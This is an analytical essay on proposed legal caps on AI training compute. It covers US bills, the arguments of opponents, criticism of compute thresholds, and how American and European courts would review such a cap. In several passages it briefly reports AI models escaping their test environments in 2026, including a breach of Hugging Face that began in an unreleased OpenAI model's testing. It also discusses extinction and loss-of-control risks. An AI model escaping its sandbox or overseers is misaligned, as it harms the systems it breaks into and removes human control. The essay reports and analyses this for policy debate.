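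Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) for systems that are already running. It would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a covered system to be able to cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. The act would not restrict training, and a company could not shut down copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

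The threshold in this bill is $100 million of computing at market prices, which would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the same $100 million would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 operations two years later. The number of operations needed to reach a dollar threshold therefore rises automatically as chips improve, whether or not the larger models are any safer.

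The bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model broke out, but an unreleased model would still have earned no revenue. This gap may exist because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

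### Captured or unused powers

The most serious objection to this case is that officials may not use their powers, or may use them as the industry wishes. A fixed cap applies whoever is in office, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an order but never has to. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary did nothing, nobody else in the executive branch could act on that ground.

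The United States has already lost one threshold without a vote in Congress. A 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of planned training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Capture could also happen through the reviewers, because the companies would choose and pay them. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act would require each reviewer to hold a federal license and show that it was independent of the industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every year. But only a handful of companies are large enough to need the service, so a reviewer that lost one client could lose much of its business. The bill would also protect reviewers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their own willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, although Fathom's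 chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes them as "accountable for real-world outcomes". They would be held accountable mainly by the threat of losing their license, which again depends on an official's willingness to act.

Officials do sometimes act. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Rep. Ted Lieu in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The administration at the time opposed heavy regulation of AI. This is only one case, but it shows that officials who generally oppose regulation may still use their powers when a particular model is alarming enough.

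Moving the decision to Congress does not stop the industry from influencing it either. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to the journalist Rebecca Kern, quoted in Broadband Breakfast. A Los Angeles Times columnist doubted that even the FRONTIER Act could pass Congress without being weakened. A cap that threatened the companies' main business would face at least as much pressure.

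The main reply to the objection is that a wrong number in a statute keeps doing harm until the legislature changes it, and the number is quite likely to become wrong. Heim and Koessler expect that better algorithms could require a lower threshold. Experience could also show that models above the threshold are harmless, which would justify raising it. Nobody can yet tell which reason will matter more. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs will grow sixteenfold during a two-year Congress.

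Congress has so far moved much more slowly than that. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Trump can still veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

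Supporters of a cap can accept the risk of setting the number too low, because the public would lose some useful models for a few years and they think avoiding a disaster is worth that loss. They can't say the same if the number is too high, because a dangerous system below the cap would then be legal to build. Fixing the number in law protects it from lobbyists, but would also stop officials from lowering it in time. An agency might also fail to lower the number, but it would have the power to do so. One compromise would be a law that lets officials lower the number and leaves any increase to Congress. The FRONTIER Act would do the reverse, letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

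## The case against limiting AI development

A cap and an adjustable threshold both let the government hold back a model before it has hurt anyone. Opponents of limits think the government should not have that power, or should almost never use it. Most accept some rules but object to slowing the technology down. President Trump acknowledged on 13 September 2026 that AI needs some regulation, though he gave no specifics, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepts "some guardrails". Opponents' reasons are independent of each other, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

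### What a cap would cost

ITIF president Daniel Castro issued a statement attacking the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. He expects more capable AI to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He calls these benefits "already tangible", while the dire risks mostly "remain speculative". He does not dismiss the risks, but he thinks researchers can work on safety while the technology advances, so a ban would give up real gains because of predictions about what AI might become.

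The weak point in this argument is that the tangible benefits come from models that already exist, and most of these could stay on the market during the pause. A cap gives up the benefits of later models, which are also only predicted. Castro could reply that further gains are a safer prediction than human extinction, because AI has been growing more useful for years and the trend need only continue, whereas nothing like extinction has ever happened. Supporters of a cap also see a trend, in the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026.

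Castro does not estimate how many lives a delay would lose, but the number would depend on how many lives AI could save each year and how long a cap delayed it. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine (an invented number), a ten-year delay would lead to 10 million preventable deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the cap would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). A cap that delayed AI by a century would have to reduce that chance by more than 1.25 points.

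Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent, the low end of Hinton's range, will think either reduction is easily worth seeking. But anyone who thinks it is one in a million will expect even a perfect cap to save only 8,000 lives, and will think that far too few to justify it. The calculation counts only people alive today, and it assumes that the cap works and that AI would not prevent some other catastrophe.

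Much of this disagreement is therefore about how likely the predicted harms are, which nobody can yet measure. Trump told reporters that people were warning about "things that won't happen". The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. The two men could agree on how much risk is acceptable and still reach opposite conclusions.

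Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and he does not want anyone to take the gamble. This is the argument from irreversible harm, which holds that extinction, unlike a mistaken ban, cannot be undone. Its supporters therefore give extinction more weight than the number of deaths alone would suggest, and no forecast can show whether they are right.

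Limits can also protect companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking "regulatory capture" when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks meant that leading companies gain from rules that hold back newer rivals. The Sanders-Casar pause could have this effect, because existing models above 10^25 operations could remain on sale while a newcomer could not train one. But the leading companies would also lose a great deal, since they could not improve or replace those models.

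### Regulating uses instead of models

A model that finds security flaws in software can help a hospital fix them or a criminal exploit them. Opponents of limits conclude that the law should punish the criminal rather than restrict the model. Schlangen objects in Reason that the Sanders-Casar bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Right-to-compute laws, such as the one Montana passed in 2025, also presume that people may use computing power as they like.

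The Trump administration took much the same approach in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools to defend their systems, including the most advanced models where appropriate.

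The order also sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which of them are "covered frontier models", so the threshold is based on capability rather than compute. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models, though Congress could still create one. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* described the order as "largely toothless".

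Criminal law deals with the people who misuse a model, and opponents of limits can point to lawsuits as a check on the companies that build it. Sacks wrote that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products make a truly damaging cyberattack possible, so they already have good reason to slow down on their own. He added that a company that finds an unreleased model frightening doesn't need anyone's permission to hold it back. Amodei had already explained that he wanted regulation as well because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

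Liability works well only when the company can pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, and it would spend far too little on prevention. Liability would also fail after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

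Laws on misuse also depend on somebody having misused the model. Federal hacking law generally requires a person who broke in knowingly or on purpose. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own testing, so there was no criminal customer to prosecute, though a court might hold the company liable for the damage. Regulating use is therefore much better suited to stopping people from doing harm with AI than to preventing harm that nobody told the AI to do.

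The law lets anyone own a kitchen knife, and the police become involved only if somebody uses it as a weapon. But it bans almost everyone from possessing nerve gas, because once somebody uses it, the police are too late to help. The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI will be more like the knife or the nerve gas. That is largely a factual question about whether an AI disaster would begin with smaller harms, early enough for people to respond, but people can still disagree about how long to wait for such evidence.

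### Rivals who would not stop

A cap restrains only the developers who obey it. Castro predicts that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does, so an American ban would give China a strategic advantage and do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". An American company could also move its training to a country without a cap.

Trump treats the US lead over China as a reason to reject both domestic limits on AI and cooperation. On 26 September, after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. He also ruled out combining the two countries' work, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026): "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist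 regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November.

A large lead is a better argument against a permanent cap than against a short pause. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for one year and still be ahead, provided China did not speed up. A permanent cap would eventually erase any lead. Officials in Trump's administration seem less sure of the lead than he is. The Straits Times reports that they worry about undercutting the US lead while Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI are challenging it.

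China has given opponents of limits some support. After Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development". Xi made similar remarks in July, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

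*Китай отговори* ("China responded"), from the Bulgarian news site Vesti, describes strict controls on AI within China, where the minister of state security has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political stability. But China still treats AI as a source of industrial growth and is unwilling to accept limits from outside.

Guo's answer is weaker evidence of what China would do if the United States offered equal limits. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, a reporter had asked him about both Amodei's call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Amodei also wanted strict export controls on advanced chips so that the United States would keep a strong lead. A Chinese official could hardly have welcomed that package, even if he favored a slowdown.

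Supporters of a cap respond by pointing to the international agreements and export controls in the Sanders-Casar bill. They also point to coordination among allies, which the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate mentions. Coordination would make it harder for companies to move, and export controls would slow a country that refused to join. But export controls also give China a reason to distrust the United States, and the agreement between those two countries matters most. The controls also have gaps, because the US government already licenses some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

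Agreement is possible on narrower questions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten promise about military decisions is much easier to make than a limit on training that inspectors would have to check, and both governments currently oppose such a limit.

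Whether China would keep developing AI, and how much chip controls would slow it, are questions of fact. People who agree on the answers may still disagree about a cap because they weigh the risks differently. Some would accept a Chinese lead to avoid an American system that nobody can control, while others think a Chinese victory would be so bad that they would accept a higher chance of losing control.

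### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

The best-known technical criticism of compute limits comes from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who does not oppose regulating AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was writing about thresholds in the 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act that triggered extra requirements but did not prohibit anything.

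Hooker mainly argues that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that the relationship keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. A developer can also improve a model after training by giving it tools or letting it do more computation when it answers a question. Researchers also cannot reliably predict how much compute will give a model a particular dangerous ability, which lawmakers need to know. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

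The 2023 order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data illustrates Hooker's point. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded the threshold by a factor of about six, but Hooker saw no sign that the model was clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of their training data.

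Hooker accepts that fixed numbers work when what they measure is stable. A speed limit or a blood-alcohol limit can last for years because cars and human bodies change slowly. For AI, she proposes that regulators rank models each year on several measures of risk and examine the top 5 to 10 percent.

Her criticism of fixed numbers applies even more strongly to caps, since a cap at 10^23 would have forbidden xTrimoPGLM altogether. But her remedy would not work for caps. If developers released 200 models a year, a rule covering the top 5 percent would always select ten. That is a sensible way to choose models for examination, but a ban would forbid those ten even in a year when all of them were safe.

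She also argues that risk depends on the whole system in which a model works, including its tools and the other models it interacts with. This supports regulating how models are used, because several weak models might be dangerous together. It gives less support to leaving developers unregulated, since somebody would still have to examine those systems.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is too far removed from risk to determine when "a risky activity may go ahead", which is how a compute cap uses it.

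Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute (Transformer, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*). Small models may outperform older large ones, but new dangers would still probably appear first in the largest models. This supports monitoring the largest models, which is all that Transformer recommends. It gives less support to a cap that must keep dangerous abilities out of reach for decades, because smaller models may acquire them later.

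*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and defends using compute as the trigger for a pause. It argues that tests of a finished model can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of, whereas a compute limit does not require anyone to predict what will go wrong. But because algorithms keep improving, it recommends letting regulators revise the limit quickly.

Experiments can show whether large models acquire dangerous abilities first and how soon smaller ones follow, but not how many harmless models a country should give up to prevent one dangerous model. A person who fears extinction might accept a cap that blocks 99 harmless models for every dangerous one, while someone who expects most AI accidents to be serious but recoverable would not.

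## Whether a cap passes as a public-welfare measure

An American court would ask whether the legislature had the power to pass the cap, and whether a reasonable legislator could have thought the cap would protect the public. It would not try to decide how many harmless models a country should give up to prevent one dangerous one. A limit of 10^25 operations would probably pass both tests if the court saw it as ordinary economic regulation. Judges would be much stricter if they thought the cap restricted speech or took a company's property.

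### Where the power would come from

Each American state has a general power, called the police power, to restrict liberty and property for the sake of public health, safety and welfare. The best-known case on its scope is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts let local boards of health require vaccination, and Cambridge did so during a smallpox outbreak in 1902. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars. At trial he offered to prove that vaccines were dangerous, but the judge would not hear the evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the fine. It knew that some doctors agreed with Jacobson, but it held that the legislature should decide "in the first instance" whether vaccination was the best way to prevent smallpox.

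A state could use the same reasoning to defend a cap on AI training. Experts disagree about superintelligence, and *Jacobson* lets a legislature choose which experts to believe. The comparison is imperfect because smallpox was already spreading in Cambridge when the board acted, whereas the worst harms from AI are predictions.

The U.S. Supreme Court also warned that a state might use the police power in a way "so arbitrary and oppressive in particular cases" that judges would have to step in. Its example was an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. The nearest equivalent under a cap might be a developer that finds a serious fault in a model above the limit and can repair it only with more training. A court could excuse that developer and leave the cap in place for everyone else.

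A state's power also stops at its borders, as the Civitas Institute, a think tank at the University of Texas at Austin, stresses in discussing AI laws. California could forbid a company from carrying out a training run in California, but the company could carry out the same run in Texas.

Congress could stop both runs, but it has no police power. It has only the powers the Constitution lists, and it would rely mainly on its power to regulate interstate commerce to impose a cap. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Angel Raich and Diane Monson used homegrown marijuana as medicine, which California law allowed. Federal agents destroyed Monson's six plants, and the two women argued that a few plants grown at home and never sold had nothing to do with interstate commerce.

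The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the marijuana growers by six votes to three. It asked only whether Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking that all homegrown marijuana, taken together, affected the national market, not whether it really did. The Court found that Congress had such a basis, because officials can't easily tell homegrown marijuana from any other kind, and some of it would leak into the illegal trade.

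A cap on AI training is an easier case than *Raich*. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations spends millions of dollars on computing and usually sells access to the model across the country. A model that a company trains only for its own use is a harder case because it resembles Monson's plants. But *Raich* allows Congress to cover such models too, since otherwise a company could train as large a model as it liked in private and decide later whether to sell it.

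The federal government has already called AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon" in its 2026 National AI Framework, according to *Constitutional Collision*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB. It used this description to justify giving the states less room to regulate development, but the same description would support a federal cap equally well.

The commerce power has limits. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. In 2012, it held that Congress could not use this power to make people buy health insurance. A compute cap avoids both problems, since training is an economic activity and the cap limits it rather than requiring it.

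A more serious threat would come from a Court that rejected *Raich* itself. *Gonzales v. Raich Wickard v. Filburn Displaced*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls Justice Scalia's reasoning in the case "a far cry" from James Madison's idea of a limited federal government. Justice Thomas, who is still on the Court, wrote in dissent that if Congress could regulate Raich's marijuana, it could regulate "virtually anything". He understands commerce as buying, selling and transporting goods, not making them. On that view, Congress might be able to regulate the sale of a model but not its training. No majority of the Court has adopted his view in modern times.

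A treaty could give Congress another source of power. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier law without a treaty behind it. If the United States joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, Congress could defend a cap in the same way.

### How the lenient test works

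A law can violate individual rights even if the legislature had the power to pass it. The Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and courts also apply the Constitution to laws that treat people unequally. How strictly courts review a law depends on which right it affects.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined this question for two other policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret. Scher is one of the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty, and both authors favor restricting dangerous AI. They argue that neither policy would affect any of the fundamental rights that courts recognize even though the Constitution doesn't mention them, such as the right to marry. One test for such a right is whether it is "deeply rooted in the Nation's history and tradition",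 and they find no right to technological innovation there. A developer has an interest in building larger models, but the law may restrict it. Courts have reviewed restrictions on business freedom very leniently since the late 1930s, and this reasoning applies to a cap as much as to a license.

Under rational-basis review, the lenient test, a law must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. Three cases show how easily a law can pass.

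**A conceivable justification is enough.** A 1984 federal law required operators of private satellite-television systems to obtain a local franchise if their cables linked buildings with different owners, but generally not if the buildings had the same owner. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforced the law, said it was "unaware of any desirable policy" behind the distinction, and an appeals court dismissed one suggested reason as "a naked intuition". The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the law in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), because such a distinction survives if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it. The justices suggested, for example, that systems serving a single owner might usually be too small to be worth regulating. The challenger had to rule out every possible reason for the distinction, while the government did not have to prove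 the suggested one or show that Congress had thought of it.

For a cap of 10^25 operations, a court would ask whether anyone could reasonably believe that stopping larger training runs would make a catastrophe less likely. The breaches that Sanders's office cited in 2026 are stronger evidence than this test requires. Sanders's data-center bill also includes findings about experts' warnings. Such findings can help a court see a law's purpose, but a law can be upheld without them.

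The challenger would not win by showing that compute is an imprecise measure of danger, because Congress could rationally choose an imprecise measure that it can apply before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) supports compute thresholds even though it concedes this imprecision.

**Lawmakers may deal with one part of a problem at a time.** Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor. It exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses, although their customers might have needed an eye examination just as much. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court accepted that the law might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases, but upheld it because a legislature may start with the part of a problem that seems most urgent.

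Critics such as Hooker object that a compute limit misses small models that become dangerous through better data or later training. In court, the government could answer that Congress had started with the largest models and might deal with the others later. The same reasoning would usually protect an exemption. Letting hospitals or the military train larger models would make a cap less consistent, but the inconsistency would not make it unconstitutional.

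**The exact number in a legal limit may be somewhat arbitrary.** The village of Belle Terre, on Long Island, let any number of relatives share a house but no more than two unrelated people. Six students renting a house there challenged the rule, and one objection was that the village had no good reason to allow two people but not three or four. In *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas* (1974), the Supreme Court answered that every line a legislature draws leaves out some people it might have included. The Court quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written decades earlier that judges must accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

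Under a cap of 10^25 operations, a company could lawfully use 9.9 × 10^24 but would commit an offense if it used 1.01 × 10^25. Nobody thinks the extra 2 percent makes a model dangerous, but a court would ask only whether 10^25 was wildly wrong. A limit of 10^16 might be, because a graphics card performing 10^13 operations per second reaches it in about 17 minutes. A student training a small program to sort photographs would break the law, and it is hard to see how banning such work could prevent an AI catastrophe. But European law already presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risks, so an American court could hardly call that number absurd. It would probably also accept MIRI's 10^24 and Aguirre's 10^27, although one is a thousand times the other.

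A number that was reasonable when Congress chose it could also become unreasonable. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court said that judges could ask whether the housing emergency that had justified rent control in Washington was over. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), it repeated that a challenger may show that the facts behind a law "have ceased to exist". If, by 2035, thousands of companies abroad had trained models above 10^25 without causing serious harm, an American developer could cite these cases to argue that the cap no longer had a rational basis. But the government could reply that some of those models might still be dangerous, and under *Beach* the developer would have to disprove that.

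A general cap also has some legal advantages over a licensing system. Mark and Scher warn that a company refused a license could claim that officials had singled it out, so regulators would need to record good reasons for treating it differently. The company might also be entitled to notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A cap that applies to everyone raises few such problems. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without giving each taxpayer a hearing, because people affected by a general rule can seek to change it through politics. A developer could still demand a fair trial over whether it had exceeded the cap.

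### When the lenient test has failed

Governments usually win under rational-basis review, but not always. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for a community of Benedictine monks in Louisiana who wanted to sell the plain wooden caskets they made. The state allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets there. To comply, the monks would have had to build a funeral parlor with embalming facilities and room for 30 people, and hire a full-time funeral director, although they did not want to conduct funerals.

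The state said that the rule protected consumers and public health. The court tested these reasons against the rest of Louisiana's law:

- The state did not require anyone to use a casket for burial.
- It set no standards for how a casket must be made.
- Residents could buy a casket from a seller in another state who had no Louisiana license.

The court therefore could find no benefit to health or consumers from the restriction. The only remaining benefit was to funeral directors, and the court held that shielding an industry from competition is not by itself a legitimate purpose. It said that judges need not accept "nonsensical explanations".

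Like the casket rule, a compute cap could protect established companies from newcomers, which was David Sacks's complaint about the call for a slowdown. However, the cap's safety purpose makes sense even if it also helps those companies. The cap would restrict them too, whereas Louisiana's funeral directors gave up nothing under the casket rule.

A state cap is closer to the casket rule. If Louisiana banned training above 10^25 but let residents use any model trained in Texas, a challenger could say that the ban protected Louisianans no better than the casket rule had. The state's best answer would be that a model can escape during training or testing, so keeping those activities out of Louisiana offers some protection. The ban also wouldn't be protectionist, because it would drive business away from Louisiana's own companies.

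A cap would be more likely to be struck down if its exemptions undid its purpose. Suppose Congress banned training above 10^25 operations for everyone except three named companies, and required no precautions from those three. They could then build the systems that the law was supposed to prevent, and the law's most obvious effect would be to protect them from competitors. Even then, the result might depend on where the case was heard. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down a Louisiana law that let only funeral directors sell caskets. The Tenth Circuit had upheld a similar Oklahoma law in 2004 and said that protecting a local industry could be a legitimate purpose.

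Laws have also failed the lenient test when lawmakers wanted to hurt people they disliked. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a rule denying food stamps to households of unrelated people, because Congress had apparently aimed it at hippies. However, hostility to a company does not invalidate a law that also has a plausible safety purpose. A challenger might quote the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which described his bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", but the full phrase is about stopping them from building machines that humans cannot control.

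State law can set a stricter test for a cap than the federal Constitution does. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government actions that restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This reverses the presumption in *Beach*, since Montana would have to show that its restriction was necessary. A local government in Montana would find it very hard to defend a compute cap. But the state legislature could amend its own statute, and Congress could pass a national cap without meeting Montana's test.

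### The European test

European Union law requires more of a legislature. A measure must be able to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. Under the precautionary principle, however, lawmakers may act against a serious risk before scientists are certain about it. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the European Court of Justice applied these rules together to a numerical limit set by the legislature.

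The case was about MMT, a manganese compound that refiners add to gasoline to prevent engine knock. In 2009, the EU limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per liter of fuel from 2011, and to 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton, which made MMT, challenged the limits in the English High Court, which asked the European court whether they were valid. According to Brick Court Chambers' *ECJ rules on validity of the Fuel Quality Directive* (2010), Afton said the European Parliament and the Council had made a "manifest error of assessment".

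The lawmakers had studies suggesting that MMT could harm human health and damage the equipment that cleans a car's exhaust. Many carmakers also advised drivers not to use fuel with metallic additives. But nobody had established the dose at which the harm began. *Strict MMT limit justified, says ECJ*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that the court upheld the limits because of the absence of "adequate and reliable data" on these risks.

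The court required lawmakers to identify the possible harm and assess it thoroughly, using the most reliable data and the latest international research, because ignorance alone did not justify a restriction. If the results were inconclusive but real harm to public health was likely should the risk materialize, lawmakers could act without full proof. The judges then considered whether the limit was manifestly inappropriate and decided that it was not.

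The EU had also presented the limit as provisional. The directive told the European Commission to assess the risks of metallic additives, develop a method of testing them and report by the end of 2012. Officials could then lower the limit, even to zero, but could raise it only if the risk assessment justified doing so. The provisional status made the limit easier to defend as proportionate, because it rested on the best knowledge available in 2009 and Afton could hope for a higher limit if the tests went well. But the number could still be wrong, and the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed about 8.3 milligrams per liter, roughly four times the EU's later limit.

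Much of this reasoning could support an EU cap on AI training. Lawmakers could point to the breaches of 2026, tests of what advanced models can do and the disagreement among experts. But they would have to assess this evidence properly, because European courts do not let the precautionary principle rest on a purely hypothetical risk. *Beach*, by contrast, allows American lawmakers to speculate. The risk that a model will break into a company's computers is well documented, but the risk that one will cause human extinction depends much more on argument and prediction, so the EU would be safer defending a cap on both grounds.

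A developer would probably argue that a ban was unnecessary because the EU already imposes milder duties at 10^25. The EU would have to explain why those duties were no longer enough, and its best answer would be the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test.

A cap on AI training would also be harder to revise than the limit on MMT. Scientists can test high doses of manganese on animals and engines without selling the fuel to the public. But researchers can learn how models trained with more than 10^25 operations behave only by training them, which a cap would forbid. If the cap could be raised only after tests proved an increase safe, it would therefore be permanent unless the rule let researchers train larger models or lawmakers accepted evidence from other countries. The more permanent the cap, the less the EU could rely on the argument that it is provisional, which helped in *Afton*.

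The precautionary principle can also be used to challenge a legislature that permits too much. Leonelli describes the principle in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* as an inner limit on the EU's broad discretion to regulate risk. In 2007, an EU court canceled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because a worker in a field study had absorbed more than the official safe level. A European government that thought a cap was too high might try a similar argument, but it would be difficult to win because training compute has no official safe level to compare with the cap.

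### Valid laws and wise laws

A court that upheld a cap would be deciding only that the legislature was allowed to pass it. For example, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the bill because its permanent, unilateral ban "goes too far". He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for several years. His objection is a good reason for a member of Congress to vote against the bill, but under rational-basis review, a judge who agreed with it would still have to uphold the law.

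Courts would be just as lenient toward many other choices. Congress could rationally set the cap at 10^24 or 10^27, require tests above 10^25 instead, or decline to limit training at all. A victory in court would therefore not help anyone choose among these policies, though supporters of the one Congress adopted might cite the ruling as proof that they were right.

American courts have upheld some terrible laws by deferring to legislatures. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* as authority when it let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labeled "feeble-minded". Courts would examine such a law much more strictly today because it interferes with a fundamental right. A cap on training is nothing like forced sterilization, but the case shows that a court's decision to uphold a law can be weak evidence that the law is good.

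The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Jacobson* that the legislature is "primarily the judge" of the public good. Someone with strong evidence that 10^25 is the wrong number would therefore have to persuade lawmakers, just as Henning Jacobson would have had to with his evidence about vaccines.

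## Speech, property and preemption: the legal objections to a cap

Courts examine a law much more strictly when it restricts speech, so a developer challenging a cap would probably begin by arguing that training a model is a form of expression. It might also claim that the government had taken its property, but winning that claim would usually bring compensation and leave the cap in place. If a state imposed the cap, the developer could also argue that federal law displaces the cap and that the cap interferes with trade between states.

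### Code, training and speech

In the 1990s, Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Export rules required a license because foreigners could download the programs, though he could have sent the same code abroad in a printed book without a license. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

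The court added that the government could still regulate code because of what it makes a computer do. The Second Circuit allowed such regulation a year later in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but they upheld an order forbidding him to post it or link to it. They applied an intermediate test instead of the strictest one because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it conveyed.

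Junger and Corley both wanted to publish programs that people could read. A compute cap would let a company publish its training program and would forbid only running it beyond a certain number of operations. Training Llama 3 405B produced 405 billion numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as a statement.

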